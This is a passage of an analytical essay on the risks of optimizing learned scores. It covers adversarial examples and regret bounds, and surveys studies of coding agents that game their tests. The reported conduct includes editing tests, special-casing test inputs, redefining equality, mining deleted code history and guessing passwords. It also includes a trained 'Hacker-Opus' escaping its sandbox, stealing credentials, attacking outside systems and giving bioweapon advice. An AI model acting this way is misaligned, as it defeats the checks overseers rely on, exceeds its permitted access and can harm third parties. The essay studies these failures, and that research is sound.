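The classifier is the same in every row. At low settings its mistake about the pattern is harmless, and someone who checked the generator there would conclude that it had learned faces very well. (Real generators only approximate this formula, and the numbers are invented.)

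The commenter who defended Grace's analogy acknowledged a similar effect in planning systems built like image generators. With stronger guidance, the plans score higher but become increasingly unrealistic. The commenter thought a realistic output that the classifier misjudges would be more dangerous than a distorted face. For example, a strong generator with a weak classifier might produce a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when the user wanted a happy person. The equivalent loophole in planning is a plan that would work but that the classifier wrongly rates as good.

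One critic argued that guidance works well for faces because faces are common in the training images, and predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce a good face, however much guidance it got. The same coverage problem arises for plans, since guidance may not produce a good solution if the training data contains few like it.

### Images optimized against a classifier

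The best evidence on what a search does to a learned concept comes from adversarial examples, images that look ordinary to people but a network confidently mislabels. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay that applies this research to Grace's argument, explains how to make them. Training calculates how to change a network's parameters to improve its answers. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates how to change each pixel to make the answer worse, and adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction. People may not notice the change.

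Ordinary testing can miss these errors completely. The essay describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, in which a network had to say which of two nested high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million samples, which puts its error rate below about three in 10 million with 95% confidence. Yet its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most of its axes. It would therefore misclassify some points on the spheres themselves, not just strange points elsewhere.

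The errors are also systematic. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on doctored images, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled as bicycles, and it then did well on normal photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell birds from bicycles but that people don't notice. The patterns that make the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs also give a high bicycle score to an image that contains them but has no bicycle. Adversarial examples often also fool networks other than the one they were made for, so checking one classifier with another may not help much.

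This counts against the third premise, but *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also reports progress. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on images that an attacker kept altering during training. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that people could see, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. Guy Gaziv and colleagues hardened classifiers of photographs in a similar way, then made larger alterations to change the classifiers' answers. Those alterations also changed what people saw, while random alterations of the same size did not. The hardened networks apparently came much closer to human perception.

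Gaziv's result also shows that precisely aimed changes can shift people's judgments. The largest changes measured 30 on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130. If people grade an AI system's plans, a strong enough search might exploit their judgments too.

This kind of training is also harder to apply to plans than to images. Developers can assume that a slightly altered photograph of a bird still shows a bird, so they can reuse the original's label. A reader of the essay pointed out that nobody has a comparable rule for plans, where a small change can turn a good plan into a disaster. The reader also doubted that developers could list the ways a superintelligent system might search for errors.

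The essay quotes a 2018 exchange on whether better training will remove such flaws. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep flaws that a powerful intelligence could find. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. The essay treats the later experiments as some evidence for Christiano's view, but warns that a function that is nearly always right on natural inputs is still unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

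### The overfitting analogy

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a second argument for trusting learned concepts in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Alex Turner made the same argument in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Both disputed the claim that training will probably produce schemers, systems that behave well in order to gain power later. Some researchers had argued that many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than not, so training would probably produce a system with one of those goals.

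Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. They use an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would answer about one new problem in 20,000 correctly. But the network generalized to new problems, so counting functions is a poor way to predict what training will find.

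For loopholes, this refutes the claim that a learned score must be arbitrary outside the training data, but it does not show that the score is right everywhere. Suppose an addition network answers 99.99% of all 100 million problems correctly and gets the other 10,000 wrong. Suppose also that the errors fall on random problems and that the wrong answers are spread evenly over the possible sums. Someone then searches for problems with a large sum, judging only by the network's answers.

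| Problems selected | Correctly answered | Wrongly answered, on average | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99,990,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Answer at least 19,900 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| Answer at least 19,990 | 45 | 4.5 | 9% |
| Answer exactly 19,998 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |

Large sums are rare, so even evenly scattered mistakes make up a growing share of the apparent large sums. This happens even though the network is equally accurate throughout and no one has targeted its weaknesses. A real network's mistakes would follow some pattern, which could make the last row better or worse.

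Belrose and Pope also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who looked for networks that fit their training data but fail on new data. They found many, often close to the good network that ordinary training reaches. In one case, ordinary training gave 98.5% accuracy on new data, while bad networks nearby scored below 53% on a task where guessing gives 50%. To find them, the researchers had to add a reward for doing badly on held-out data. This supports the optimists, because it shows that bad networks can be plentiful and nearby without ordinary training reaching them. But a search for high scores under a flawed measure can act like that added reward, because it selects whatever the measure scores too highly.

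A network can also generalize well but learn the wrong concept. A reader commenting on the essay described an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The reader took the ease of the fix as evidence against the view that training produces an arbitrary goal. But someone had to know which two concepts the original data had failed to separate.

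### What happens when a hospital searches harder

Belrose and Pope consider strong selection in an imagined hospital. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, they expect the chosen plan to be an adversarial example, such as one in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never perform the surgery.

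They use this to argue that the system would not scheme. They expect the classifier to give its lowest estimates to plans full of words like "checking" and "cleaning", because those simple features separate safe plans from risky ones in its training data. Plans to hack a server or blackmail the administration would not get estimates as low. This is a plausible reason to expect many extreme errors to involve dull plans rather than ambitious and dangerous ones.

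In the hospital example, the patient still doesn't get the operation. A plan that scores very well without any surgery is a loophole in the ordinary sense, and Belrose and Pope predict that searching hard will normally produce one. Their essay is therefore good evidence against treating every loophole as deliberate scheming, but it can't support the third premise, because the hospital example contradicts it.

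### How small the average error would have to be

The third premise can hold if the average error is small enough. Let e be the average size of the error over the training data, and D(a) the share of the data that plan a makes up. The error on plan a cannot exceed e/D(a), because a larger error would by itself push the average above e. If the rarest plan has share m, no error exceeds e/m. By the same reasoning, the errors on any two plans add up to at most e/m. A system that picks the top-scoring plan can therefore lose at most e/m compared with picking the best one, because the loss comes only from overrating its choice or underrating the best plan.

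This guarantee is useful when the list of plans is short. If each plan makes up at least 1% of the data and the average error e is 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.01. But if the plans are texts of 1,000 tokens, with 50,000 choices for each token, the rarest text makes up at most one part in 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of the data. No achievable average error is low enough to give a useful guarantee for every such text.

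A single mistake in the learned score is enough to cause a large loss. Suppose a loophole makes up one millionth of the data and is worth 0, but the learned score gives it 1. The score is right about everything else, and the best honest plan is worth 0.9. The average error is only one millionth, but a maximizer picks the loophole and gets 0 instead of 0.9.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves general results of this kind about regret, which is how far a system falls short of the best it could have done. For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the system near a reference policy. The results show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur.

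Best-of-n tests by Huang and colleagues give some support to Grace's expectation that better learning reduces the problem. A larger reward model turned a loss of accuracy into a gain, at least for school mathematics.

Values have two further disadvantages compared with faces. A critic and a defender of Grace's post agreed that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but cannot judge every plan. A picture that looks like a face to everyone is more or less a face, but a bad plan can fool its judges, as in Shah's example of the diamond pictures, and the people who supplied the labels would not notice the resulting error. The critic also noted that mistakes in pictures do almost no harm. If one face in a million comes out as green goo, the user discards it and the developers can correct the model. An AI system making very important decisions might not leave anyone the chance to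 correct it.

### Whether anything has to select such inputs

The defenders' best answer is that these errors matter only if something searches for them, and that no such search is necessary. People who want a realistic image of a face sample one instead of searching for the highest face score. When a critic said that a more thorough search for high scores would produce something horrifying, a defender replied that people usually don't run that search unless they want a horrifying image.

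Grace makes a related point about agents, using the example of a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. No part of this robot looks for ways to make the house tidier, so Grace would not expect it to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house. Grace also expects buyers to prefer systems that stop well short of maximizing, because a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal too hard is a bad product. Turner's reflective agents would also not exploit the errors, because they avoid searching for their own mistakes.

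The training method affects whether this answer holds. According to *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, imitation seems less risky because the system only has to match its examples. But when developers train a main system on feedback from a learned helper, such as a reward model, the training objective rewards exploiting the helper. People can keep correcting the helper, but the main system may find new errors faster than they can fix them, or may learn to trick the people instead.

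So the answer is strong for image generators and for language models that only imitate. It is weaker for systems that developers train or steer to do better than their examples, because that requires something to pick out the better outputs. The commenter who gave the essay example argued that writing a really good essay depends on recognizing one reliably, not on producing many typical ones. A defender replied that both abilities matter, and that developers can keep retraining the evaluator as the generator improves. This would help if retraining corrected the evaluator's errors before the search had exploited them much, but neither side had evidence about whether it would.

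### Assumptions in the argument from learned concepts

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Tails | Needed once a system selects strongly by the learned score. Grace's discussion of values does not mention it, and a low average error does not establish it. The reward-model measurements in *Catastrophic Goodhart* bear on it only indirectly. |
| Independence | Not stated. Adversarial examples suggest that errors follow patterns a search can exploit, and Belrose and Pope expect such errors in their hospital example. |
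| Prior coverage of loopholes | Needed, and argued for by defenders who point out that generators sample typical outputs. Grace argues for it in the case of systems made of fixed rules. It weakens as guidance or training against a learned score gets stronger. |
| Prior coverage of good plans | Easily met for faces, which fill the training data. Needed for tasks where the best plans are unlike the examples, and not argued for there. |

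## Coding agents that exploit their tests without being perfect maximizers

A coding agent is a language model that reads a program, runs commands, edits files and looks at the results in a loop until it decides it has finished. Developers usually judge its work with automated tests, both in training and when comparing it with other agents. The agent writes a version, revises it a few times and usually stops once the tests pass. It resembles a satisficer more than an argmax maximizer, since no coding agent scores every possible program and picks the best.

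Coding agents exploit their tests even though they are not perfect maximizers. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that recent models were gaming its tasks. In one of METR's cases, mentioned in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a model misled the scoring program by tampering with the function that reports the time. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that models also found leaked solutions in the data describing a task and copied the grader's answers. In all these cases, the agent could reach the loophole while it worked.

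This shows that a system can exploit loopholes without being an argmax maximizer. Measuring how often agents do so requires tasks on which an exploit is easy to recognize.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

ImpossibleBench makes ordinary programming tasks impossible by using a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test may require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. Any program that passes must therefore have broken the instructions. The benchmark covers 103 short problems and 349 bug fixes in real software projects. Each task has two versions, one with a single wrong expected answer and one with an extra test that contradicts an existing test.

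The prompt told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the bug-fix tasks whose tests included one wrong expected answer, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only three of 103 (2.9%).

Zhong and colleagues sorted the exploits that agents used on bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests into four kinds. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test's inputs and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Others redefined equality so that a comparison would succeed whatever the values were. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time.

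People edit inconvenient tests and write special cases for them, so if a model learned from human code, its training data probably included both. Redefining equality to pass a test is less common, but it uses a normal feature of the programming language. None of these exploits required searching an enormous space of plans.

ImpossibleBench removes every honest way to pass its tests, so the only plans that score highly are loopholes. The honest choice is to stop and report the problem, which scores nothing on the tests. GPT-5's rate of 76% therefore does not mean that it cheats on three-quarters of ordinary bug fixes.

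Some passes may also come from confusion. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program prefer a new setting over an outdated one, but the altered test passed only if the outdated one took priority. The agent gave the outdated setting priority and said this kept the program compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. A second model checking for exploits accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits in the short problems but only 42% to 65% of those in the bug fixes, which affects any estimate of cheating rates that relies on a model to detect it.

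### Looking for an answer that is not there

Gui used the opposite design, with tasks that have an honest solution but no loophole. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The projects' programmers had already solved these problems, so an agent could in principle look up the answers. Gui therefore cut off internet access and deleted all later versions of the code from the stored history. The agents could read files but not change them.

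The agents looked for the answer anyway. Some used ordinary version-control commands to check for later versions of the code. Others searched the underlying raw storage for deleted versions, or the rest of the machine for hidden tests or another copy of the code. The results on the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM divide as follows.

| Model | Tasks with at least one attempt, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash | 9 each |
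| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 each |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 each |
| Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 each |

(This count leaves out queries about installed packages in one task about a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Some of the other flagged actions, such as listing the installed libraries, could also be innocent.)

Claude Opus 4.8's only suspicious action across all 20 tasks was one such package query. No model made an attempt on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address in a file header and adding a label for an image format. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks.

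In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's programmers had published a fix and tried to download it. When that failed, it checked whether the connection worked and looked for later versions on the machine. Then it gave up and worked out the fix from the code. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be in the copy.

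Gui attributes the behaviour to a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked the answer. This fits the models' continued attempts where the shortcut could not help. It also fits Millidge's view that networks repeat learned solutions, although here the learned solution is to try a loophole. But Gui did not observe the training, and there is a more innocent explanation for part of the behaviour. A programmer with a bug in Linux would normally check whether somebody had already fixed it, and Gui's description of the prompts includes no instruction against this.

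ImpossibleBench found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, whereas Gui found more attempts on harder tasks. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. ImpossibleBench counts only exploits that work, and an agent has to understand a complicated project well enough to get past its tests even when it cheats. Gui counts attempts, which become more tempting when honest work stalls.

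### How common the tricks are before training

The arguments from prior coverage depend on how often a model would use a loophole before anyone trains it against a score. In small open models, that rate ranges from almost never to fairly often. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models on a number puzzle with an exploitable checker, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a reward-hacking rate of 4% at the start and 41% after fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B had a rate of 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

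If a training method samples 16 responses to a problem, a trick that the model uses 4% of the time appears in about 48% of these groups, so training has plenty of chances to reinforce it. A one-in-a-million trick, like those in the earlier examples, appears in about one group in 60,000.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes how the rarity of exploits can keep a model from learning them. The researchers trained models with a checker that could be fooled and tracked how far its scores rose above those of a secure checker. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the models learned the task, and much of it came from genuine but buggy attempts that the weaker checker missed. The researchers could not produce high rates of reward hacking in any training run within their budget, so they fine-tuned models on examples of exploits instead.

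Other researchers supply the missing knowledge themselves. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) either describes the exploits in the prompt or trains the model on documents about the testing environment. It takes both methods from Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, led by Monte MacDiarmid. These experiments can show how training affects a model's use of a loophole it already knows about, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would discover one unaided. The second method is realistic in one respect, since a model may well read about test environments in its ordinary training data.

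*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of larger open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight settings, five of which did not involve code. In one, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an agent had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could get full marks by making up that article's summary.

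The later model in each pair exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often. The rate roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings and rose by 43% elsewhere. Part of this increase comes from greater ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough into the complicated tasks to cheat. The researchers could not say whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

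All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at the higher level, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. If reflection kept these models away from loopholes in general, as Turner hopes it would for an agent with the right values, more reasoning should have reduced exploits overall. But Turner's argument concerns plans that fool the agent itself, and these models exploited tests that someone else had written.

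### A model trained on tests known to be faulty

The November 2025 study was among the first to show that rewarding certain exploits in training can make a model behave worse elsewhere. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic went further in August 2026 with *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model of Anthropic's Opus class on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable, to approximate a training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

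The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit its environments and then did much worse things in simulations. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked an outside company's systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing the systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack in the same tests.

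Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no obvious grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it cared about its own survival or about rewards beyond the current task. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

This is close to what Turner calls a grader-optimizer, at least while a grader is present. Turner had guessed that it would be "very, very hard" to get an agent to aim at a grader's output, but ordinary reinforcement learning on faulty tests seems to have produced something like such an agent here without anyone specifying that aim. This counts against the hope that reward only reinforces particular habits and seldom becomes a goal. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and its behaviour might also come from many habits that together look like one goal.

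Giving a model good values first may not prevent the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it character training, based on either assigned rules or a set of values, and then trained it on coding environments that it could exploit. Character training did not prevent reward hacking on impossible tasks like those described above.

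The harm here is far less extreme than the outcomes in Yudkowsky's examples, such as a universe of microscopic smiley faces, but it is not confined to tampered tests. Hacker-Opus carried out its attacks in simulations, after training that its makers had deliberately left unprotected, and it always aimed to get a good mark on a limited task. Still, some of the simulations copied real incidents in which models from several developers had gone beyond their tests and attacked outside systems. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible factor behind such incidents.

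### Instructions, hidden tests and permission to stop

Telling a model not to cheat usually reduces how often it cheats, but the size of the reduction varies enormously. The table combines figures from ImpossibleBench and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the ImpossibleBench rows, both prompts instructed the agent not to edit the tests, and the stronger one also instructed it to stop and explain any contradiction.

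| Model and task | Weaker or no instruction | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, bug fixes | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, bug fixes | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |

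The same kind of instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's exploits on short problems but removed less than a fifth of those on bug fixes. On computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 used exploits more often with the instruction than without it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming the exact exploit reduced its use for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They point out that developers will seldom know every exploit, so real prompts cannot be so specific.

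Restricting access to the tests works better. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved honestly. Honest performance recovered when agents could read the tests but not edit them. This restriction was especially effective against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. But it did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or redefining equality. This is a small example of the pattern Arbital described, in which forbidding one bad plan leaves similar ones available.

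Permission to stop can also greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on bug fixes with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the missing-article setting of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, permission to skip an impossible item reduced the rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. These agents apparently had no strong preference for cheating over an honest alternative that the instructions explicitly accepted. That is good evidence for the optimists, but it also shows how much agents' behavior depends on whether a good plan is available.

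### Newer models and falling rates

Newer training has often lowered the rates. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, although more capable models tended to cheat more across all developers. Mythos Preview had lower rates than Opus 4.6 in every comparison in the table. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

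The improvement has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In Gui's FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Kimi K3 looked for the answer in four of ten, while the older Kimi K2.7 Code did so in none. A model's ranking also depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the worst of the Claude models in ImpossibleBench but one of the two least likely to exploit the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

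A falling rate of cheating can mean that developers repaired the tests, that training improved the model, or that the model recognized it was being tested. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Another Claude model searched samples of the training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task. In a large family of coding environments, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

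Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The low rate of rewarded cheating therefore mainly shows that the environments seldom reward it. Even a 0.06% rate would produce 600 rewarded examples in a million episodes, and the classifier may miss some cases, as the ImpossibleBench monitors did.

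Some tasks in Anthropic's computer-use environments opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so training rewarded guessing common ones. Anthropic then built a test from similar tasks in which this problem had not come up during training. Every released Claude model tried to get credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tampered more seriously with the computer it was using in about 20% of runs. On a separate test of other exploits, such as searching for files with the answers, its exploit rate was about 15%.

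An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded exploits or left room for them, and Anthropic withdrew those environments. It had tested new environments before use, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the exploits. This is direct evidence that a test can look sound because no model that has tried it so far was capable enough to break it.

Rare exploits are even easier to miss. In one of several thousand trials by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a program outside its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its records and found that the older Fable 5 had done the same thing. If the true rate were one in 3,000, there would be about a 90% chance that the exploit never appeared in a test of 300 runs.

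It is harder to rule out that models recognize when they are being tested. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the prompts did not. The rate stayed roughly constant during training, and Anthropic thinks most of these mentions did not lead to an exploit. A few days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. But awareness of testing does not always make a model behave better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected that it was in a benchmark and took this as a reason to look harder for the answer.

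### Directly reinforced habits or an endless supply of loopholes

Optimists think developers accidentally rewarded particular tricks and can train them away. Gui supports the first claim by treating the behaviour as a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence. Two results support the second. Claude Opus 4.8 had a clean record in Gui's environment, which Anthropic did not build, and the starting version of Hacker-Opus attacked nothing until its makers trained it on faulty tests.

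Critics reply that training selects for whatever the tests miss, so fixing one test only changes which exploit comes next. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. Anthropic also wrote in its assessment of the recent security incidents that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. The clearest example so far is the exploits in the computer-use environments that older models had not found.

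A lower rate on a known exploit fits both readings, since critics accept that developers can train a model out of a trick they have found. GPT-6 Astra's 0% is less informative than it looks for this reason, because OpenAI based the test on an incident it already knew about. Three other observations would distinguish the readings better:

- **New kinds of exploit.** If developers have trained away a general tendency, models should also leave alone loopholes unlike any that the developers have repaired. The credential test points the other way, because password guessing appeared in tasks that had not rewarded it.
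- **Attempts as well as successes.** If the behaviour is a habit that rewards maintain, attempts should fade once they stop paying. In Anthropic's coding environments, they still occurred in at least a fifth of episodes.
- **What stronger models find in audited tests.** If each new model keeps finding exploits that the previous audit missed, the critics are right about the supply. Anthropic reports that weaker models can find more of these exploits when they have much more computing time and better prompts, which gives some hope that audits can keep up.

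So far these observations support the critics' claim that exploits keep appearing and the optimists' claim that developers can reduce the ones they know about. There is still little evidence on new kinds of exploit, and most of it comes from the companies that trained the models.

### The three assumptions in the record

| Assumption | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Tails | Little direct evidence, because a test that a program either passes or fails has no extreme scores. The loopholes score the same as honest solutions, so light tails would not have prevented them. |
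| Independence | Contradicted. In ImpossibleBench, only programs that break the instructions can pass. Elsewhere, agents look for exploits more often on tasks where honest work is difficult. |
| Prior coverage of loopholes | Many exploits are ordinary programming tricks, and one small model used them 4% of the time before training. Rarer ones can stay hidden, as in EleutherAI's training runs, but reinforcement learning and greater ability have brought more of them within reach. |
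| Prior coverage of good plans | Very important. Exploit rates are highest where no honest plan can pass, and for several models they fall sharply when the instructions let the agent stop or ask for help. |
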